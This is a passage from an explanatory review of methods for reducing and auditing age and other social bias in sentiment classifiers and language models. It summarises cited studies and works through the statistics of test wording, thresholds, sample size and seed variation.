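A developer whose classifier fails an age test can fine-tune it again to make it treat age groups alike. Developers can delete or rebalance training examples, but this often leaves in place the associations the model learned in pre-training. Researchers have also tried adding altered examples to the training data, penalising unequal treatment during training, and retraining only the parts of the network that seem to carry the bias.

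### Adding counterfactual pairs

Counterfactual data augmentation copies each training example that contains an identity term, swaps the term and keeps the label. If "My elderly neighbour loved it" is labelled positive, the training set gains "My young neighbour loved it", also labelled positive. *FairLangProc* (2025), which describes a software package for this kind of work, distinguishes a two-sided version that keeps both sentences from a one-sided version that keeps only the altered one.

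Suppose 70 of 100 reviews that mention "elderly" are negative, compared with 40 of 100 that mention "young". Two-sided augmentation keeps every review and adds a copy with the two words swapped. Each word then appears in 200 reviews, 110 of them negative, so both words are equally associated with negative labels. Swapping every review and discarding the originals would only reverse the imbalance.

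The method depends on word swaps that make sense, which are hard to produce for age. In *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025) worked with ordinary text in which 54,971 sentences mentioned an age group. Plain word swaps altered about 18,000 of these sentences, but a human checker approved only 23% of a sample of the results, compared with 40% for gender. A stricter program, which used a language model to check grammar and context, raised the approval rate for age to 78% but altered only 1,306 sentences. Görge and colleagues explain that writers seldom mention age unless it matters to the sentence, whereas "he" and "she" appear everywhere.

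### Retraining on reworded questions

In *Bias Testing and Mitigation in Black Box LLMs using Metamorphic Relations*, Salimian, Uddin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three open models on altered test questions. The questions invite prejudiced answers, for example by asking whether young or old people are more stupid. The study measures these answers, not sentiment.

The researchers drew 385 training questions and 385 test questions from the same collection. They reworded each one in six ways, for example by reversing the order of the groups or adding "For the sake of academic curiosity" at the start. With the originals, that made 2,695 training questions, each paired with a fixed reply such as "I can't answer that." They added the same number of ordinary factual questions so that the models wouldn't learn to refuse everything. This method is looser than counterfactual augmentation because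 it teaches a model to decline to compare two groups rather than to give them the same score.

The table shows the share of test questions that each model answered without bias, before and after fine-tuning. The last column is the average of the three gains, in percentage points.

| Category | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | DeepSeek-R1 8B (distilled) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 15.6 → 61.0 | 39.7 → 64.9 | 30.6 → 92.2 | 44.1 |
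| Profession | 28.1 → 76.9 | 48.3 → 69.9 | 35.6 → 80.3 | 38.4 |
| Ability | 65.2 → 99.0 | 86.0 → 98.4 | 62.6 → 94.8 | 26.1 |
| Body | 46.2 → 89.9 | 78.2 → 91.4 | 66.0 → 82.9 | 24.6 |
| Race | 69.4 → 98.2 | 94.0 → 99.0 | 49.9 → 86.0 | 23.3 |
| Gender | 77.4 → 97.7 | 90.6 → 98.4 | 63.9 → 88.3 | 17.5 |
| Religion | 81.0 → 99.7 | 95.3 → 99.7 | 75.8 → 89.1 | 12.1 |

The age score rose the most, partly because it had the most room to improve, but it was still the lowest score in both Llama models afterwards. Fine-tuning removed 54% and 42% of the Llama models' biased answers about age, compared with 97% and 89% of those about ability. Age did about as well as ability only in the DeepSeek model.

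Accuracy on ordinary questions fell by 0.6 to 1.4 points, and none of the drops was statistically significant. But ordinary questions, such as what the pH of water is, don't test whether a model has become too cautious when asked about people. It would be useful to also test questions about people that have a correct answer, such as whether young or old people are more likely to need hearing aids.

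The test questions use the same three sentence patterns, rewordings and list of groups as the training questions. A model could therefore do well by learning to refuse whenever a question compares two groups. All seven categories also appeared in training, so the study can't show whether the effect extends to a group the model wasn't trained on.

### Penalties for unequal scores

Counterfactual pairs can also enter the loss directly. The training program runs both versions of a sentence through the model and adds a penalty if the outputs differ:

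loss = classification loss + λ × fairness penalty

The number λ sets how much the penalty for unequal treatment counts relative to getting the label right. Huang, Zhang and colleagues developed this kind of penalty for models that write text, in *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*. Da, Bossa and colleagues (2024) later used it on sentiment classifiers, in *Reducing Bias in Sentiment Analysis Models Through Causal Mediation Analysis*. The penalty is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the classifier's outputs for the two versions.

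Suppose the probabilities of positive and negative are (0.90, 0.10) for one version and (0.80, 0.20) for the other. The cosine is 0.991, so the penalty is only 0.009, while the classification loss for a correct label at 0.90 is 0.11. The penalty therefore needs a large λ to have much effect. Da and colleagues chose 1,000 for one model and 10,000 for another, which would raise the penalty for this pair to 9 or 90. As in an audit, a smaller gap means little if accuracy has fallen.

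### A reward for treating age groups alike

Cao, Cheng and Wang (2024), in *AGR*, built a reward specifically to reduce age bias. They, too, measured answers to questions. Their age groups were 10 to 29, 30 to 59, and 60 or over.

They first fine-tuned general language models on questions and answers about age. Next, they trained a second model to score answers, using pairs of answers that five annotators had rated for fluency, logic and age bias. Finally, they adjusted the first model to earn higher rewards, with a limit on how far it could drift from its earlier behaviour. If Q is the quality score of the answer for each age group, the reward is

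reward = Q(young) + Q(middle) + Q(old) − λ × (sum of the differences between groups)

For example, let the scores be 8, 8 and 6, and λ be 0.5. The scores add up to 22, and the differences between each pair of groups add up to 4, so the reward is 22 − 0.5 × 4 = 20. Three answers that each score 7 earn 21. The model therefore earns more by giving equally good answers, even though their total quality is lower.

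Cao and colleagues tested four models on two sets of questions. In all eight comparisons, accuracy was lower on questions about old people than on those about young people. The average gap was 5.0 percentage points in the original models, 4.4 after training with an ordinary reward, and 2.8 after the same kind of training with the age reward. Accuracy rose for every age group with the age reward, but most of that rise also occurred with the ordinary reward. For Qwen1.5-7B on one set, accuracy on questions about old people went from 58.4% to 78.8% with the ordinary reward and to 83.7% with the age reward.

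The test questions came from the same two collections as the training data. Cao and colleagues did not report accuracy on unrelated tasks or test for other biases, such as gender or race.

*Beyond Model Weights* (2026) tests diffusion language models, which fill in a text over several rounds instead of writing it one word at a time. Fine-tuning lowered the average bias in question answering across 11 social categories, and adding a fairness term usually made the reduction more even. Age was among the four most biased categories before fine-tuning, and the ranking mostly stayed the same afterward. The exceptions were two versions whose bias scores were close to zero in every category.

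### Retraining only some layers

Changing every weight to fix one bias can damage what the model has learned about sentiment. Da and colleagues tried to limit the damage by finding the layers that contribute most to gender bias and retraining only those. They used two BERT classifiers, one fine-tuned on SST-2 film reviews and one on Amazon product reviews.

They made gender-swapped pairs from the reviews, 493 for films and 8,000 for products, and used **causal mediation analysis** to trace the effect of the swap through the network. The method changes one neuron at a time and measures how the output responds. For an original sentence z and its swapped version z′,

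indirect effect of neuron i = |output for z − output for z with neuron i set to its value for z′|

Suppose "The situation makes the boy feel sad" gets a positive score of 0.30. The researchers run the same sentence with "girl" in place of "boy", copy the value of one neuron, and substitute it for that neuron's value in the "boy" run. If the score becomes 0.31, that neuron's indirect effect is 0.01. They averaged each neuron's effect over the sentence pairs, then added up the averages within each of BERT's 12 layers.

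The largest totals were in the last four layers of the film model and the last three of the product model. Da and colleagues retrained these layers and the classification layer using the penalty described above, and froze the rest.

The analysis doesn't clearly show that gender bias sits in the last layers. BERT keeps one list of numbers for each word and one for a marker at the start of the text, and the classifier reads only the marker's final list. The researchers examined only the marker's neurons. Any word change that affects the score must change those neurons by the last layer, so swapping "Tuesday" for "Thursday" might produce much the same pattern.

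On the study's own test, retraining those layers reduced gender bias in both models and gave higher accuracy than retraining the whole network with the same penalty. The test used Kiritchenko and Mohammad's emotion templates, which are quite unlike film or product reviews, so it is stronger evidence than a test on more reviews would have been. However, the swap was still between male and female words.

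The accuracy figures also come from the templates, where a word like "angry" or "happy" reveals the answer, so they don't show whether the models got worse at classifying reviews. The bias measure compares all the scores for male sentences with all those for female sentences, so opposite gaps in different pairs can cancel out. However, the researchers also plotted the differences within pairs, and those shrank too. They did not test for age or race bias.

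### Fine-tuning against prompting for emotion labels

Herbert, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models*, compared fine-tuning with prompting on a task close to sentiment analysis. Models read a description of a person in a photograph and chose from 26 emotions. The researchers made male and female versions of 1,000 descriptions and tested whether the models chose each emotion more often for one gender.

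Researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B to reduce its bias, using 100 other descriptions, each written in a male and a female version with identical emotion labels. They also tried three prompts: an instruction to disregard gender bias, a matched pair of examples, and a request that the model explain its reasoning.

Before any intervention, one emotion out of 26 ("pleasure") differed significantly by gender. After fine-tuning, none did. Among the prompting methods, the instruction and the request for reasoning each left one emotion with a significant difference, and the matched examples raised the number to five. Herbert and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning removed detectable bias and that prompting did not help.

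The drop from one emotion with a significant difference to none is very weak evidence that fine-tuning reduced bias. At the usual 5% level, 26 tests of an unbiased model would produce about 1.3 significant results on average, and if the tests were independent, they would produce none about 26% of the time. The total number of labels is better evidence. The original model assigned 3.0% more emotions to women than to men, and the fine-tuned model assigned 0.5% more. With the three prompts, the difference was between 1.9% and 2.6%.

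Salimian and colleagues also found prompting unreliable. When they added seven worked examples to the prompt, the share of unbiased answers fell from 54.7% to 40.8% in one Llama model and from 76.0% to 68.8% in the other, but rose from 54.9% to 61.0% in the DeepSeek model.

Herbert and colleagues trained and tested on the same kind of description. They did not compare the predicted emotions with the annotators' labels, so accuracy may have fallen undetected. The original descriptions also include the person's age, so they could be used to test for age bias.

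### Tests that resemble the training data

The four main studies leave different questions open:

| Study | What it measures | Age tested? | Test text unlike the training text? | Accuracy afterwards | Groups outside the training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salimian and colleagues | Answers to questions | Yes | No | Little change on ordinary questions | None tested |
| Cao and colleagues | Answers to questions | Yes | No | Higher on age questions, otherwise unknown | None tested |
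| Da and colleagues | Sentiment | No | Yes, but with the same kind of swap | Higher on templates, unknown on reviews | None tested |
| Herbert and colleagues | Emotion labels | No | No | Unknown | None tested |

Success on a test that resembles the fine-tuning examples is weak evidence of reduced bias, because a model can learn the test's pattern without changing much else. A classifier fine-tuned on pairs with "elderly" and "young" may score those two words alike and still give lower scores to "pensioner" or "granddad". *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) reports a similar problem in speech recognition, where training on altered accents improved recognition only for the accents used, and errors on some accents increased in one type of model.

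Training on counterfactual pairs may also fix one kind of bias and leave another. *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models* (2024) tested this on BERT models that predict occupations from biographies. Training on the pairs did not effectively reduce the equal opportunity difference between real men and women. Similarly, a sentiment model could learn to score text about older people fairly and still misclassify text written by them.

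Some of the apparent improvement may come from fine-tuning itself. Görge and colleagues checked this for gender by fine-tuning three models on unaltered text as well as on text with swapped terms and fewer stereotypes. On one question-answering test, where zero means no bias, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.112 before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on the altered text lowered the score to 0.056 or 0.077, depending on the swapping method, but fine-tuning on the unaltered text lowered it further, to 0.016. Accuracy on an everyday reasoning test fell from 60.0% to about 54% with either kind of text. Of the four studies in the table, only Cao and colleagues included a comparable control, the ordinary reward.

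Reducing one bias can also worsen others. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (Chand, Baca and Ferrara, 2025) tested four methods on ten language models, targeting race, religion, gender or profession. A score that combines sensible language with a lack of stereotyping improved significantly for the targeted category in 20.6% of cases and worsened significantly for the other categories in 31.5%. Only one of the four methods changes a model's weights, and the study covers neither age nor sentiment, so these rates may not apply to fine-tuned classifiers. They are still a good reason to retest gender, race and religion after reducing age bias.

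A convincing experiment on age bias would fine-tune two copies of a sentiment model on the same reviews, adding age-swapped versions of those reviews for only one copy. It would then compare the two models on age words and sentence patterns absent from the training pairs, and on labelled reviews by older writers.

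## How wording, thresholds and sample size change an audit's result

Two auditors can test the same model and reach opposite verdicts. They may word their test sentences differently or allow different score gaps between groups, or one may use too few sentence pairs to catch a rare failure. If the model writes text instead of labelling it, they also need a tool to score that text, and the tool may itself be biased.

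### Forty rewordings of seven templates

In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) fine-tuned RoBERTa on valence data from the 2018 competition to label text positive or negative. They tested it for gender bias, but not age bias, with Kiritchenko and Mohammad's seven emotion templates, then reworded the templates in 40 ways and repeated the test. One rewording changed "The situation makes ___ feel ___" to "___ is feeling ___ due to the situation". Some only replaced the full stop with an exclamation mark.

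For each wording, a paired t-test showed whether the model scored men significantly higher, women significantly higher, or neither. Thirteen of the 40 rewordings gave a different result from the original template:

| Result with the original template | Rewordings | Men higher | Women higher | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men higher (6 templates) | 35 | 25 | 1 | 9 |
| No significant difference (1 template) | 5 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

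The direction of the bias was more stable than its statistical significance. Of the 40 rewordings, 28 favoured men and one favoured women. Most of the changes were between a significant and a non-significant result, and a small change can push a gap across the significance threshold if it was already close. The paper doesn't report gap sizes for sentiment, so it doesn't show how much they changed.

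Some rewordings also change the meaning a little. For example, "___ made me feel ___" became "I was ___ because of ___'s behavior", which attributes the feeling to something more specific. Seshadri and colleagues say they aimed for similar content, not exact paraphrase. Even so, if an audit uses only one template, its result can depend on the wording chosen. Of the six rewordings of "The conversation with ___ was ___", three showed a significant gap and three did not.

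The effect was much larger in a test that used only one template on a pre-trained model, "___ is ___", with a person in the first blank and a trait in the second. The model linked 22% of positive traits more strongly with men than with women. With "was" instead of "is", that share rose to 67%, and with "can be described as" it fell to 6%.

### Rewording in 2026

Recent studies have mostly reworded the prompts given to large language models, not the test sentences given to fine-tuned classifiers. In *BiAxisBias* (2026), eight models each made a two-way choice about 200 statements, with the question worded in five equivalent ways. At least one wording changed the choice in 17.1% of the 1,600 cases. But prompted models can also change their answer when asked the same question again. On a matched set of 320 cases, the choice changed in 10.5% of cases across three wordings and in 6.3% across three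 identical repeats. Much of the apparent effect of wording was therefore ordinary inconsistency. This problem doesn't arise with fine-tuned classifiers, which normally give the same output for the same text.

Other results also show biases whose direction is stable but whose size is not. In *BanglaBBQ* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini's bias score in English stayed positive across three prompt wordings but ranged from 0.264 to 0.475. The ranking of models was less stable. In Bangla, Qwen3-8B was the least biased of three models with one wording and the most biased with another, although a change of software between runs may have contributed. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), new wordings changed the size of a bias in six models' decisions about moral dilemmas but not its overall pattern.

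Rewording can also change which questions a model answers. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) asked a model to rate the intelligence of people in different places. Reversing the rating scale raised its refusal rate from 10% to 61% in one setting. If an audit scores only the answers, the two versions cover very different sets of questions.

Auditors can account for the effect of wording by writing several paraphrases of each template before running the model, and reporting the range of results as well as the average. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues recommend this for anyone who extends their templates. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) used 54 prompt variants, made by combining three versions of each of three prompt parts with two orderings (3 × 3 × 3 × 2), but left the benchmark's sentences unchanged. A fine-tuned classifier takes no instructions, so its auditor must reword the sentences themselves.

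### Faulty test pairs

Many published test pairs have faults that no paraphrase will fix. Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021), in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, examined four benchmarks that use pairs of sentences to measure stereotyping. They drew up a list of faults, from spelling mistakes to comparisons between unrelated groups, and checked samples of about 100 tests from each benchmark. The share of tests with no fault was:

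| Benchmark | Part | Free of faults |
|---|---|---|
| StereoSet | choosing a word | 6% |
| StereoSet | choosing the next sentence | 0% |
| CrowS-Pairs | all | 3% |
| WinoBias | pronouns that need world knowledge | 22% |
| WinoBias | pronouns that grammar settles | 38% |
| Winogender | all | 58% |

Kardkovács and colleagues used the age pairs in CrowS-Pairs to test 14 sentiment models, which failed 13.2% of the pairs on average. However, CrowS-Pairs was designed to test which of two sentences a language model assigns a higher probability, and some of its faults matter less for sentiment. In one pair, the boy who enjoys a pirate ship is an eighth grader in one sentence and a first grader in the other. Blodgett and colleagues object that this isn't a harmful stereotype, but a sentiment model should still give both sentences the same label.

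Another pair, "He is Asian and nerdy" and "She is white and outgoing", changes race, gender and the description itself, so different sentiment scores are justified. The 3% therefore makes CrowS-Pairs look worse as a sentiment test than it is, but the 13.2% doesn't cleanly measure age bias either.

CrowS-Pairs has only about 87 age pairs, so two people could check them all against a written list of faults in an afternoon, then report the failure rate with and without the doubtful pairs.

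### Choosing between 0.05 and 0.2

The limits of 0.05 and 0.2 on a pair's score gap both come from published work. To interpret such numbers, Huang and colleagues, who measured bias in text generators, average the difference in positive labels over all possible cut-offs from 0 to 1. They do this because a developer often doesn't know what cut-off a customer will use to call a score positive.

If the young version in a pair scores 0.62 and the old version 0.45, they get different labels whenever the cut-off lies between those two scores. The share of possible cut-offs that do this equals the gap between the scores, so it is 17% here and would be 5% for a gap of 0.05.

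A shop that knows how it will use the scores can do better. Suppose it gives a bonus to whichever of two employees has the higher average comment score, provided they differ by at least 0.02. Comments about older customers make up 40% of one employee's comments and 10% of the other's. Then

unfair difference in averages = (0.40 − 0.10) × mean score gap

The first employee falls behind by 0.30 times the mean score gap. To keep that shortfall below 0.02, the difference that decides the bonus, the mean gap must stay below 0.02 / 0.30 = 0.067. A mean gap of 0.2 would put the employee 0.06 behind, three times that difference. A limit of 0.05 would be safe for this use if it applies to the mean gap and not only to individual pairs.

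If the shop instead sends every comment labelled negative to a manager, it should set a limit on the flip rate, counting only flips towards negative. For example, if it gets 10,000 comments a month about older customers and can tolerate 20 going to the manager only because of the customer's age, the limit is 0.2%.

Auditors also set a threshold when they decide which labels count as different. *Fairness Testing in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), which tested sentiment labels from three prompted models, treated "mixed" and "neutral" as the same label. This is defensible, but it can only lower the number of failures.

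Auditors should set the threshold before running the model, because once they have seen the results they can easily choose one that the model passes. If they also publish the score for every sentence, readers can apply thresholds that suit their own uses.

### No flips in 121 pairs

A model can also pass because the test is too small. In Hadj Kacem and colleagues' audit of financial models, FinBERT changed its label in 0.58% of the pairs that differed in one attribute. Suppose a classifier flips equally rarely on age, and an auditor runs 121 independent pairs, the number of sentences in Díaz and colleagues' first test. The chance of seeing no flips at all is

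(1 − 0.0058)¹²¹ = 0.9942¹²¹ ≈ 0.49

So about half of such audits would report no age bias in a model that has some.

The same formula shows how much bias could remain after a perfect result. With a true flip rate p, the chance of no flips in n pairs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

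The approximation works well once n is above about 30.

| Independent pairs | Chance of no flips if the true rate is 0.58% | Highest rate compatible with no flips |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 75% | 6% |
| 121 | 49% | 2.5% |
| 515 | 5% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | almost zero | 0.1% |

A shop that needs a flip rate below 0.2% would need to see no flips in about 1,500 pairs. If some pairs flip, the auditor should report a range. Six flips in 1,000 pairs is a rate of 0.6%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 0.2% to 1.3%.

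Comparing age swaps with neutral swaps takes many more pairs. Suppose a model fails 11% of age pairs and 10% of pairs in which only a neutral word changes. An auditor would need about 14,700 pairs of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Using the same base sentences for both kinds of swap can reduce the number needed, because some of the variation between sentences cancels out.

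### Why 2,100 sentences may count as 200

These calculations assume that the pairs are independent, and most test sets break that assumption. In *Fairness Testing in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, the researchers made 21 altered versions of each of 100 texts, for 2,100 in all. If a model is unsure about one of the original texts, several of its 21 versions may flip together. A standard formula estimates how many independent texts such a set is worth:

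effective number = total / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of versions per text and ρ is the correlation between results for versions of the same text. The study doesn't report ρ. If it were 0.5, the 2,100 texts would give as much information as about 190 independent ones (2,100 / 11).

This problem is worse in template tests, since one template can produce a thousand sentences. The survey *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) lists the small number of templates as a limitation of Kiritchenko and Mohammad's corpus. If seven templates all pass, the exact version of the formula above gives 1 − 0.05^(1/7) = 35%, so about a third of all similar templates might still fail. Inserting more names into the same seven wouldn't change that figure.

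An auditor with limited time should therefore write more base sentences and use fewer versions of each. The analysis should also group the versions of each sentence. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* treated all 54 variants of a prompt as dependent when calculating statistical significance.

### Training the same model again

A larger test gives a more precise result for one copy of a model, but another copy trained on the same data may behave differently if its random seed differs. The seed is a number that determines training choices such as the order of the examples. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, fine-tuned a speech-recognition model six times on the same 460 hours of recordings, changing only the seed. They measured the word error rate, roughly the share of words the system gets wrong.

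The error rate for Black speakers, the worst-served group, varied by 4.68 points between the six runs. The usual margin of error for a single run, which reflects only the choice of test recordings, was 1.76 points wide. In a test of accents, nearly four times as many recordings made the margin of error one-ninth as wide but left the variation between runs almost unchanged.

The results for age were different. In a smaller set of nine runs, the seed accounted for 4.9% of the variation in the age gap, while the degree of audio compression accounted for 90.8%. Compression affected the age gap far more than the seed did, but the gap could still have varied from run to run.

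Speech recognition is very different from sentiment analysis, but there is some evidence that the random seed matters for text models too. Ginjala and colleagues cite a study of toxic-comment classifiers in which changing only the seed could move a model from the best to the worst balance of fairness and accuracy. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025), accuracy on one language task had a variance of 18.22 across five seeds, or a standard deviation of about 4.3 points. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ross and Lopez had earlier found that bias varied between runs of their multilingual sentiment models.

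Whether an audit needs to test more than one trained copy of a model depends on the audit's purpose. A company that will deploy one particular copy needs to test only that copy. If it retrains the model, it should repeat the audit, even if the training data haven't changed.

A researcher who claims that a dataset or a debiasing method reduces bias needs several runs. If σ is the standard deviation of the mean score gap between runs, two single runs of the same method will differ by up to

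1.96 × √2 × σ ≈ 2.77σ

about 95% of the time. With σ = 0.01, a new method would have to reduce the gap by more than 0.028 before a comparison of one run with one run meant much. According to *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), comparisons across several seeds are rare because fine-tuning large models is expensive. That is a weaker excuse for small sentiment classifiers.

A developer could also train several copies and release the one with the smallest age gap. This is reasonable, but that copy's small gap will be partly luck, so the developer should test it again on new sentences before publishing a figure.

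### Sentiment classifiers as measuring tools

Researchers often use a sentiment classifier to measure bias in text generators. They ask the generator to write about people from different groups, score the texts with the classifier and compare the average scores. If the classifier gives lower scores to text that contains "elderly", the generator will appear biased against older people even if its texts about each group are equally positive.

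In 2020, Huang and colleagues had language models write 1,000 continuations for each prompt about people with different names, jobs and countries. They scored the continuations with Google's commercial sentiment service, a BERT classifier fine-tuned on film reviews, and a simple program that counts positive and negative opinion words. They included the word counter because the other two might be biased, whereas its word list contained none of the names, jobs or countries in the test.

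The word counter was less accurate than BERT, classifying 69.6% of film-review phrases correctly against BERT's 92.7%. On 100 generated sentences, its scores also correlated less strongly with human ratings (0.67 against 0.79). But when two tools with different weaknesses both show a gap, the gap is less likely to come from either tool. The study did not test age, which it lists as future work. Anyone using such a word list to test for age bias would first have to check whether it contains "old" or "elderly".

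Two studies from 2025 used only fine-tuned BERT models to score answers. Reddy and colleagues scored answers from GPT-4 and Llama 3 for sentiment and for tone, such as happy or angry. They acknowledge that the scoring models may be biased but didn't measure the bias. Giramata and colleagues scored the sentiment of answers to 500 questions, including one about the challenges an "elderly teacher" might face with new technology. They don't mention bias in the scorer when they discuss the study's weaknesses. Neither paper identifies the exact scoring model, so nobody can test separately whether age words change its scores.

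Reddy and colleagues' results suggest that their tone measure picks up a lot besides bias. When they removed every identity term from the prompts, GPT-4's answers changed tone in about 2,200 cases, which they counted as fairness faults. Paraphrasing the prompts alone produced around 2,000 such changes. In their examples, a paraphrase keeps the person's group the same, so most of the changes from paraphrasing probably reflect instability in the generator, the scorer or both.

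A researcher can separate the scorer's bias from the generator's by swapping age words in the generated texts. Suppose texts about young people score 0.70 on average and texts about elderly people score 0.61, a gap of 0.09. The researcher replaces the age words in the texts about elderly people with words for young people, changes nothing else and scores the texts again. If their average rises to 0.66, about 0.05 of the gap came from how the scorer treats the age words, and 0.04 came from what the generator wrote. This method works only where the text still makes sense after the swap.

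As another check, Huang and colleagues had people rate sentences about designers and accountants that a model wrote before and after the researchers reduced its bias. The distance between the ratings for the two occupations fell from 0.333 to 0.056, where 0 means no difference, so the improvement didn't depend on any of the three tools. However, the comparison used only 50 sentences per prompt.

Large language models used as judges are also sensitive to wording. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two such judges on ten questions, using two differently worded but equivalent instructions. Switching instructions reversed the majority verdict in five of the 20 judge-question pairs.

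### Praise that scores as positive

Even an unbiased sentiment classifier can miss ageism expressed in kind words. Psychologists call this benevolent ageism, in which people treat older adults warmly but assume they are less capable and need help. Sojib and colleagues found many examples in their 594 machine-written stories. One story includes the sentence "Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change", which presents an older woman's ambition as surprising. In another, a character learns to speak confidently "without apologizing for her age".

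The researchers didn't run a sentiment classifier on the stories, but words like "eager" and "confidence" would probably score high. A test based on average sentiment could then find that a generator treats older people as well as younger ones, or better. Sojib and colleagues argue that sentiment measures may overlook such assumptions, and they looked at what happens to the characters instead.

Younger people helped the main character in about 55% of the stories about older adults, while people of the character's own age helped in 8%. Sometimes the helper took over, as when a daughter decided to renovate her father's home and told him it was for his safety. A language model coded the stories, so these percentages also depend on its coding. Older characters solved their own main problem in 46% of stories and younger ones in 57%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

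A positive label on "What a sweet old man, and surprisingly quick on the till!" may be correct for a shop's purposes, because the customer was pleased. But the label is not evidence that customers see older staff as competent. To find that out, someone has to read the comments and record whether they praise people for their work or for managing it at their age. Sojib and colleagues suggest involving older adults in this kind of evaluation.

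### What a pass leaves open

One well-made pair is enough to show that a classifier treats two ages differently. Even if the classifier passes every pair, an audit can't rule out such differences, because the 3/n limit shrinks as the test grows but never reaches zero, and it applies only to sentences like those in the test.

Text after release may differ from the test text in topic, style and the way people mention age. Models that perform almost equally in testing can differ widely after such a change, as Ginjala and colleagues' speech models did. On new recordings of the kind used in training, the six runs had error rates within 0.04 points of each other. On recordings from another source, the rates differed by up to 8.57 points. Choosing the run that did best on the familiar kind would have meant choosing the one that did worst on the other source.

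A shop can reduce this risk by testing after release too. It could collect real comments that mention a person's age, swap the age where the sentence allows it, and have people label the rest. If 2% of comments mention someone's age, the shop would need 25,000 comments to find 500 that do. Even if all 500 allowed a swap and none flipped, the true flip rate for comments like these could still be 0.6%.
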